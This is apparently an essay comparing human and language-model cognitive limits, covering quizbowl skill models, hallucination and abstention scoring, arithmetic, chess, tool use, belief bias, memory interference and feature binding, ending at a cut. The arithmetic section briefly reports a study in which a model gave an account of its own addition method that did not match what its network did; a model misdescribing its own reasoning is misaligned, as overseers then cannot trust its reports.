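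Their method, CAIMIRA, extends item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is σ(s − d), where s is the player's skill, d is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A player with one skill number who is better than another on one question must be better on all of them. CAIMIRA gives each player several skills and uses

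σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + r₂(s₂ − d₂) + … + rₘ(sₘ − dₘ)),

where each r is how relevant a skill is to the question, and the r values add up to 1. The program estimates relevance and difficulty from the text of the question.

Suppose a person scores 2 and 0 on two skills, a machine scores 0 and 2, and every question has a difficulty of 1. On a question that is 70% about the first skill, the person has a 60% chance of answering correctly and the machine has a 40% chance. On a question that is 70% about the second, the chances are reversed. Their average skill is the same, so a model that gives each a single skill score would not show this difference.

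Five skills were enough to fit the real data. People did best at working out what an indirect description refers to, which Gor and colleagues call abductive recall. For example, one clue to Mount Olympus is only that Homer described the place as free of storms and bound in aether. Large language models did best on history and events, where the clues are complicated but name specific people and places, as in a question about the man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle (Richard I). People and models both did well on scientific facts. The other two skills were recalling well-known cultural figures, which was fairly easy for everyone, and untangling complex sentences, where systems that could look up documents had an advantage.

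| Group of questions | One person | Team of 15 people | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest indirect clues | 76.2% | 85.2% | 49.5% | 76.2% |
| Hard, mixed topics | 74.9% | 84.2% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| Scientific reasoning | 87.1% | 92.4% | 88.6% | 94.1% |
| Geography and politics | 85.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| All questions | 84.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the team of 15 had almost the same overall accuracy, but the team was 36 points ahead on the hardest indirect clues. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore "human-level" on average in this game, but its strengths and weaknesses were clearly different from the team's.

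However, the human advantage is narrower than the study's summary suggests. The summary says that people outperform AI systems at abductive and conceptual reasoning, but GPT-4 Turbo trailed a single person in only one of these five rows, and GPT-4o had caught up there. The choice of "hardest" questions may also exaggerate the gap. Gor and colleagues fitted their model to about 70 AI systems, many of them weak, but to only 20 human players and teams, so a question could count as very hard mainly because AI systems got it wrong. The gap could also be understated, because the questions had been public since 2011 and Gor and colleagues warn that the models may have seen them in training.

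Nobody appears to have refitted this skill model to the systems of 2025 or 2026, but there are related results. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compares language models with players of a Japanese quiz app and finds that the models had more trouble than people when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number. Machines have overtaken people in overall accuracy. Four *Jeopardy!* champions beat the University of Maryland's quizbowl system 190–160 in 2019, but the system scored 70% and people about 55% on a recent set of questions that Carroll describes.

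Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, put 23 expert players and 16 AI agents on mixed teams. Some questions were easy for the people and hard for the agents, and others were the reverse. The question writers had aimed for this, so the result shows that such questions still exist but not how common they are. Teams reached the right answer after discussion in 5.5% of the cases where neither the people nor the agents started with it.

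### Knowing when not to answer

Watson's threshold for buzzing followed from the rules of the show. If nobody else could answer, a contestant would gain on average by buzzing whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Rivals lower this threshold because they may take the clue if the contestant stays silent. If there is one rival, who would gain a fraction r of the clue's value on average, a contestant who wants the largest lead should buzz when the chance of being right is above 1/(2 + r). For a rival who always answers and is right 85% of the time, r is 0.7 and the threshold is 37%. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) likewise reports "surprisingly aggressive" thresholds for the first buzz, and conservative ones after a rival has answered wrongly.

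Language models often guess when they should decline to answer, and so produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives two reasons. One is that some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The other is that most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

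Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On an ordinary benchmark, it scores 60 if it declines to answer the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses. With a *Jeopardy!* penalty of one point per mistake, guessing gains 10 points and loses 30, which brings the score down to 40. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, as on *Jeopardy!*, and at t = 0.9 it is nine.

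When it announced the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

A benchmark that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly above the other model, although o4-mini made almost three times as many mistakes. The comparison suggests that hallucination depends a good deal on what developers reward. Students also guess when a test has no penalty for mistakes.

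People still seem to judge their own answers better than language models do. Sung and colleagues ran 93 quizbowl matches with 17 human teams and three language models, and found that the models buzzed too readily with wrong answers and too cautiously with right ones. People usually buzzed more than half the time when their current answer was right, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers had set the buzzing thresholds using easier questions. The models also made errors as odd as Watson's. When asked to identify Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, they answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, and no human player gave an answer so far from the right one.

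In the tournaments between mixed teams of people and AI agents, 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of the agents'. Given the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. A person might also have thought of Willy Wonka, but would probably have waited for another clue. Gor and colleagues found that when people and agents disagreed on bonus questions, where teams could confer, choosing an answer by the agents' stated confidence was little better than chance. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may be better at judging when they are right.

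## Does a general system gain the strengths of narrow ones?

In 2011 faul_sname predicted that a general AI would be far better than people at any task where narrow programs already were. Logos01 objected that a program doesn't gain the abilities of the other software on its computer. Neither could check, because nobody had yet built a general system. We can now test the prediction with language models, and arithmetic and chess are good tests because narrow programs are far better than people at both.

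### Arithmetic without a calculator

According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025), the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Language models run on much faster chips. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. But all of that arithmetic goes into running the network. To calculate 347 × 286, the network has to produce the digits of the answer as text, using whatever method it learned in training.

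GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was poor at multiplication. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 4% from *Faith and Fate* for four-digit numbers. Models sometimes got the first and last digits of a product right even when the full answer was wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn both patterns without learning to multiply.

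Newer models do much better. *Are LLMs any good at mental math* describes an informal test with seven increasingly long multiplications. *LLM Mental Math*, updated in June 2026, reports a later run in which 67 models answered each question five times.

| Digits in the two numbers | Average of all models, earlier run | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 96% | 100% |
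| 3 and 3 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 and 4 | 66% | 100% |
| 5 and 4 | 58% | 100% |
| 6 and 6 | 24% | 100% |
| 7 and 7 | 10% | 100% |
| 9 and 9 | 0% | 100% |

The two columns exaggerate the progress, because the earlier average includes many small models. OpenAI's reasoning models already got six of the seven questions right in the earlier run. The test also has only seven questions, and the last one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is the kind of product that could have appeared in a model's training data. Patil and colleagues used new problems and asked seven mostly older models to write out their steps. The stronger models got more than half of the eight-digit multiplications right, but all seven failed at 15 digits, even though the test accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true product.

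Addition is easier, so errors there are more surprising. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without a tool, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, which may have discouraged written working, but the researchers tried several other prompts and none did much better. Newer models may be more accurate.

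Two kinds of mistake account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. In one, the model misaligns the numbers, as if one were written in the wrong columns. In the other, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

The carrying slips seem to occur independently. If a sum has n columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, and the chance of a slip at each is p, the model avoids all such slips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10. With p = 0.02, the model avoids these slips in 92% of 20-digit sums, which have about four such columns, but in only 68% of 100-digit sums, which have about 19. An ordinary adding program doesn't make these slips, however long the sum is.

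### How models add

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the network adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which was not what they had observed in the network.

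*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study mainly of Meta's Llama models, describes a similar patchwork, which it calls a bag of heuristics. Some neurons promote answers within a certain range, and others promote answers with a certain pattern of digits. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, several separate mechanisms contribute to the right answer, and each is flawed.

Wrong answers can also show that a model has learned part of a rule. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplications by a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. The model had apparently learned what makes the tens digit odd or even without learning to calculate the digit itself.

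Such a method works for short numbers but not for long ones. If a network can only narrow a six-digit sum to a range of 5,000 numbers, knowing the last digit still leaves 500 candidates. Reasoning models get further by writing out intermediate steps, much as a person uses paper, but this doesn't always give them a general method. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes four-digit multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. A person who knows long multiplication needs a new times table for this, but no new procedure. A small reasoning model, R1-7B, got every problem wrong on its first try and solved only 26% of them within 32 tries. Larger models may do better.

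The arithmetic evidence supports Logos01's argument well. These networks run on chips that add and multiply very reliably, but they had to learn their own, less reliable ways of doing both.

### Chess without an engine

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading language models of February 2026 play 40 games of chess against each rival, without tools or a list of legal moves. The models received the position and the earlier moves as text. After an illegal or badly formatted move, a model had three more tries before it lost the game. Google's best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, perhaps because the models had memorised common openings. Leaving the king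 in check was a frequent error. Chess engines generate their moves from the rules, so they don't make such mistakes.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated the strength of newer models from 32 games per model against engines of known strength. The ratings use the scale of the chess website Lichess, and the human figures are for fast games.

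| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

With only 32 games, each estimate could easily be off by a hundred points. Even so, the Elo formula predicts that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score less than 5% against the median grandmaster, who would have no real chance against Stockfish. In 11% of 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's preferred move was a mistake that lowered the expected win rate by 10% or more. At that rate it would make about four mistakes in a 40-move game.

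Models were weaker still in 2025. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked language models alongside Maia-1100, a version of the Maia program that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and Maia-1100 came first. Some tests make the models look worse than they are, though. *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis* (2025) describes an impossible position with a white pawn on White's first rank. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all gave it a numerical score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it. But Stockfish also scored it, so accepting such a position is poor evidence of weak play.

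The models' strengths also varied between games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess in the *Game Arena* tests but lost money at two-player poker. GPT-5.2, which came fourth at chess, won the most at poker. Specialised programs had already beaten top professionals at poker. A general model evidently learns each of these skills separately, to the degree that its training teaches it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak at chess compared with an engine, but it may still be stronger than most people. Lichess gives new players a provisional rating of 1500, and the Elo formula predicts that Gemini would score 98% against an opponent whose true strength was 1500. Leading models can also multiply nine-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head. faul_sname was partly right about both tasks, but the models got these abilities from their own training and remain far worse at both than the narrow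 programs that the prediction relied on.

### Three ways to acquire a narrow skill

A general system can acquire a narrow skill by training on it, by writing and running code, or by calling a program that already has it.

Training puts the skill into the network, so the model can use it without outside help, but it is hard to make the skill extend beyond the training examples. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Much longer training, which cost $50,000 in one run, did not help.

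*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small network that scored 0% on complete multiplications. It had learned to split problems like 983 × 43 into simpler products such as 900 × 40, and it usually got those right, but it then had to add as many as nine of them in a single step. The format was partly responsible for the failure, since the network could add two numbers almost perfectly and might have managed nine by keeping a running total.

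Developers also have to make some choices before a model's main training ends. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) finds that some changes that greatly improve arithmetic in networks trained from scratch, such as marking each digit's position, often can't help a large model whose main training is over. Extra chess training can also leave gaps. *ChessArena* reports that Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained further on chess, made illegal moves 0.2% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 30.7% of the time without one.

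Code avoids the problem of length because one line of Python can add numbers of 5 digits or 500, and the model needs to know only which operation to ask for. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on long sums when it could run code, though it occasionally made errors because it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) also reports an advantage for code as problems grow. With written working alone, several models got almost no answers right once a problem contained more than four operations. Code works best when a short, exact procedure exists, and a strong chess program is much harder to write than a program that adds numbers.

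A model that can call an existing program doesn't need to write one. If it sends each chess position to Stockfish and copies the reply, it plays as well as Stockfish. The model has to identify when the program is useful, describe the task in a form the program accepts, and pass on the result. Developers can also train models to do this. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes two reasoning models with full access to ChatGPT's tools and training in how to use them.

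Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model of 3 billion parameters to a separate chess network of 240 million, using extra layers that feed the chess network's internal activity into the language model. They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a certain file. They then trained the system in repeated rounds to explain its moves, using the chess engine Stockfish to filter out bad examples. Over those rounds, the system's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. When they removed the chess network from the version rated 1782, its rating fell to 514, the same as that of a model that lost all 32 of its games.

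The chess network therefore supplied most of the skill, but the language model did more than repeat its moves. In positions with at least five good moves, the two chose differently 54% of the time. The combined system was still weaker than the chess network alone, so some ability was lost in connecting them. For accurate use of chess concepts in its explanations, it scored 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, and may have favoured its own style.

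### Is a model closer to its tools than a person is?

In 2011 faul_sname argued that a machine could use a calculator more directly than a person can, and Logos01 replied that some translation would remain. Current systems support both points. A language model usually has to write its request and read the result as text, so it uses an interface as a person does, but a faster one.

Suppose a person and a model each use a program to add two 60-digit numbers, then copy out the answer. A random digit carries log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, the person would need 40 seconds to enter the numbers and 20 to copy the result. A model that puts three digits in each token needs about 50 tokens for the numbers and the code, and 20 for the answer. At 100 tokens a second, plus one second for the program to start, it would finish in 1.7 seconds. The addition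 itself takes a tiny fraction of a second in both cases.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person, paid $30 an hour | 60 seconds | $0.50 |
| Model that calls the program immediately, at $10 per million tokens | 1.7 seconds | $0.0007 |
| Model that first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 52 seconds | $0.05 |

The speeds and prices are assumptions, but they show that the model's advantage depends on how it uses the tool. A model that goes straight to the program is about 35 times as fast as the person, but one that deliberates at length before a simple sum loses almost all of that speed advantage and much of its cost advantage.

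The reliability of a model that uses tools is harder to compare with a person's. If the model decides to use a tool, enters the problem and copies the answer correctly 99% of the time at each step, it completes about 97% of tasks without error. People also forget to use calculators and mistype numbers. Bie and colleagues did not give people the same sums and a calculator, so their results don't show who would make fewer mistakes.

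Access also depends on what developers provide. The rules of *Game Arena* didn't allow the models to use an engine, while OpenAI connected o3 to tools in ChatGPT. Logos01 was right that nothing guarantees the connection, but it is usually easy to make, and a developer who makes it once gives the tool to every copy of the model.

### What survives of the inference

The evidence shows that running on a computer is not enough to give a general system the strengths of narrow programs. A general system can come close to a narrow program's performance if it has access to the program, recognises when to use it and can describe the task to it. Describing the task is easy for sums and chess positions but harder elsewhere. For example, a tax program may calculate perfectly, but someone still has to decide which payments count as income.

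People can use the same programs, which weakens the inference further. A person and a language model that both copy Stockfish's moves play equally well. The model's remaining advantages are speed, lower cost and the ability to run in many copies at once. These matter little in a single game of chess but a great deal in work that requires thousands of small calculations.

This also affects whether to score a model and its tools as one system. OpenAI reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, when it could run Python. The company warned against comparing this with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam much easier. The combined score is the useful one for an employer, or anyone else who wants to know what a system could do in practice, provided that the system will have those tools when it is used.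 The unaided score is more informative about whether the model shares human cognitive limits, because a model that is weak at arithmetic can still get the right answers with a calculator.

If a model has Python, a fair human baseline is a person who also has Python and knows how to use it. In Bhaskar and colleagues' system, the boundary between model and tool is unclear because the chess network is a separate program, but its activity feeds directly into the language model. They reported the score both with and without the network, which avoids having to decide whether it is part of the model or a tool.

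## Which limits of language models are human ones, and which are their own?

Language models make many of the mistakes people make, but not always for the same reason. A model can copy a mistake from text that people wrote, and some tasks are hard for any system with limited resources. Other mistakes, which people rarely make, come from how developers build and train the models. A shared mistake supports the view that models have human limits only if the same limit causes it in both.

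### Belief bias in logic problems

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, the argument "All birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; therefore penguins are birds" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, which becomes obvious when snakes replace penguins. In a 1983 experiment cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

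Lampinen and colleagues gave the same newly written logic problems to people and to several language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, more accurately when belief and logic agreed. On much easier problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were accurate and content made little difference.

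They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants must choose which two to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

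In this experiment, people as a group did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and they also did better on the realistic rules, though for two of them the difference was only marginally significant.

The resemblance extended to individual problems. Models tended to be more confident on the syllogisms and easier problems that people answered faster. But the models' errors on the card task partly differed from people's. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often and were more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break the rule.

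Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why language models share humans' belief bias. The models may have learned it from bad inferences in human writing, or they may have developed it independently, because most statements in their training text are believable and a model that assigns higher probability to believable statements predicts that text better. Training a model on true statements but no human reasoning could separate the two explanations. If the bias comes from human inferences, that model should not have it.

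Imitation could preserve a bias like this. It can average out mistakes that vary from person to person, as it does in the chess models that learn from human games, but not a mistake as widely shared as belief bias.

### Where in training do biases arise?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage affects a model's biases more. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

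Each measurement compared the model's answers to a neutral question and to a version that contained a trigger for the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the model had to say what share of a budget it would allocate. In the version with the trigger, it first had to say whether it would allocate more than 74%. If the answer moved towards 74%, the model had the bias.

The models' patterns of bias grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. All three scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ranking in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

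Fine-tuning still affected how much bias the models showed. On one measure of belief bias, both original models scored close to zero after pretraining. After their usual fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brings it out.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the tendency came from human errors in the text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and swapping the instruction data doesn't remove those differences. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites the result as evidence that models inherit biases from their pretraining data, but the experiment's design doesn't support a claim that strong.

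Song and colleagues name two other sources. One is fine-tuning on people's ratings of a model's answers, which passes on the raters' biases. The other is the network's design. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which can make the order of information matter regardless of the training text. A model may therefore give too much weight to what it reads first, as a person might, but for a different reason.

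### Do reasoning models still show belief bias?

Language models confuse logical validity with plausibility when they answer immediately, but much less when they write out their reasoning. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on syllogisms that covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and plausible or implausible conclusion. The models included Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary language model, and Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

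| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, implausible | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

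The content effect is the average advantage of having belief on the side of logic:

CE = ½[(A_VP − A_VI) + (A_II − A_IP)],

where A is accuracy, the first letter says whether the argument is valid (V) or invalid (I), and the second whether the conclusion is plausible (P) or implausible (I). For Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers, the two differences are 39 and 31 percentage points, which average 35. A score of 1 would mean that the model judged arguments purely by their conclusions, and 0 that conclusions made no difference.

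Writing out its reasoning steps nearly removed Qwen3-14B's bias, but its immediate answers were still strongly biased. Its extra training therefore seems to have given it a way to correct those answers without changing them much. Similarly, people who take longer on the card task do better. Both results fit resource rationality, since judging by plausibility takes little effort and is often right, while careful checking takes time.

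Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a direction representing validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Models in which the directions were more alike had larger content effects, and making the directions less alike reduced these effects and raised accuracy.

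This is good evidence about the cause in these models. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that dual-process theory best explains the human version of the bias. In that theory, a slower analytical system can overrule a fast intuitive one. Researchers can't add a direction to a person's brain activity to test whether validity and plausibility are mixed up there too.

Results for a wider range of models are harder to interpret. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. They report that belief bias averaged 10.8 percentage points, ranging from less than 2 for the best models to 46.9 for the weakest. But half the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and they grouped these with the unbelievable ones.

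Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems on which belief and logic supposedly agreed were invalid arguments, but only 20 of the 78 on which they conflicted. A program that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored content. The formula that Bertolazzi and colleagues use would give it a bias of 0. The large bias scores may therefore partly reflect a habit of answering "incorrect". The small bias scores of the best models are more informative, and suggest that belief bias on simple syllogisms had nearly disappeared from the strongest systems by 2025.

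Researchers were still working on the rest in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that scored systems by

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

so that a biased system lost points even if it was usually right. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), uses a language model only to translate each statement into formal logic, and a theorem prover then decides whether the conclusion follows. The prover can't be swayed by beliefs about birds, though the translation still could be. Like a calculator, it gets around the model's weakness without curing it.

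### Old values that get in the way of new ones

Someone who parks in a different place every day may walk to yesterday's place by mistake. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted psychologists' tests of this effect for language models. A model reads a long list of pairs, such as "tools: ruler" and "landform: valley", in which each category's value changes repeatedly. It must then give the latest value for every category.

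The main experiment used 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 values for each. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly. With short lists, a model's wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As the list grew, they came from much earlier, and eventually many were words that had not been on the list.

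Longer lists also mean more text, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time when it had to report two categories and less than 5% of the time with 46. Longer values also lowered accuracy, and every model scored below 40% when each value was ten words joined together.

The task needs very little memory, so it does not impose this limit on every finite system. Storing the latest values of 46 categories, each drawn from 400 possible words, takes 46 × log₂ 400, or about 400 bits. A short program that overwrites each old value with the new one would make no mistakes.

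The likelier cause is the way language models retrieve information. Their networks use a mechanism called attention, which compares what the model is looking for with every earlier token and takes a weighted mixture of the best matches. In a simplified case, the latest value has a match score m points higher than each of the n − 1 older values. Its share of the mixture is then

eᵐ / (eᵐ + n − 1).

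| Values in the category | Share of the latest value, if m = 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 27% |

Each old value competes only weakly with the right one, but 399 of them together outweigh it. The share falls along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of n, and the middle of that curve is nearly straight, much like the measured decline. This is only a plausible explanation, because real models combine many attention mechanisms in many layers, and Wang and Sun did not trace the errors inside a network. If it is right, the limit applies to systems that retrieve by similarity without deleting anything, not to bounded systems in general.

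Wang and Sun say that people do better than language models because their recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference. They base this on earlier psychological experiments and did not give their own task to people. Nobody could keep 46 changing values in working memory, so an unaided person would probably do very badly on the full task from the start. The older experiments support the claim that people resist further interference better when they have only a few things to remember. Song and colleagues write that interference impairs models much more than people, but they cite Wang and Sun for this.

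### Confusing the features of several objects

A person who glimpses a red circle and a blue square sometimes reports a red square. To avoid this mistake, the visual system has to track which features belong to the same object. This is called the binding problem. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that take both images and text, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have the same difficulty.

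The models could find an object with a unique colour however many others surrounded it. When the target was unique only in its combination of features, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they did worse as the number of objects grew. They miscounted even fairly small groups, but did better when the objects looked more different from one another. They also made more errors describing scenes that offered more chances to swap features between objects. People show similar patterns when they have too little time to look at each object in turn.

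Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors result from an efficient way of representing things. Suppose objects vary in five features, each with ten possible values. A network with one unit for every kind of object would need 10⁵, or 100,000, units and would learn nothing about green squares from green circles. A network with one unit for each value would need only 50 and could recognise combinations it had never seen. But if two objects appear together, the second network has no record of which features belong to which object unless it uses an extra process, such as attending to one object at a time.

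This is the best example here of a limit that comes from the task. Any learner, whether a brain or a network, that has to handle new combinations with limited resources benefits from sharing features between objects. But this sharing should cause errors only when a system processes many objects at once. People can usually avoid them by looking longer. A model has the whole picture available for as long as it needs, so whether it makes these errors depends on whether it has learned to go through the objects one by one.

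### Reading while doing sums

People also rely more on what is plausible when their minds are busy. A distracted reader may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested seven language models for the same habit by placing the parts of addition problems between the words of a sentence. In one condition the model had to solve the sums before answering a question about the sentence, in another it could ignore them, and in a third there were no sums.

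Solving sums generally widened the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, though not for every type of sentence. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, since both stayed close to 100% accuracy. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the presence of the sums seems to have caused their difficulty, rather than the work of solving them.

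Emura and Sugawara also ran a small version with people.

| Condition | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 95% | 92% | 2.5 points |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% | 6.4 points |

The gap grows in the expected direction, but the table covers only 14 people, who each saw 65 sentences. Each percentage is based on at most about 150 answers, so chance could easily shift a gap by 5 points. For this reason, Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical test on the human data, and they rely mainly on earlier experiments for the claim that people behave this way.

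It is also unclear what limited resource the sums use up in a model. A person has one deliberate line of thought, so the sums and the sentence compete for it. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token whether or not it has a sum to solve. But the sums put more text between the words of the sentence, which could make the right words harder to retrieve. Emura and Sugawara deliberately compare only behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

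### Does a similar error curve imply a similar mechanism?

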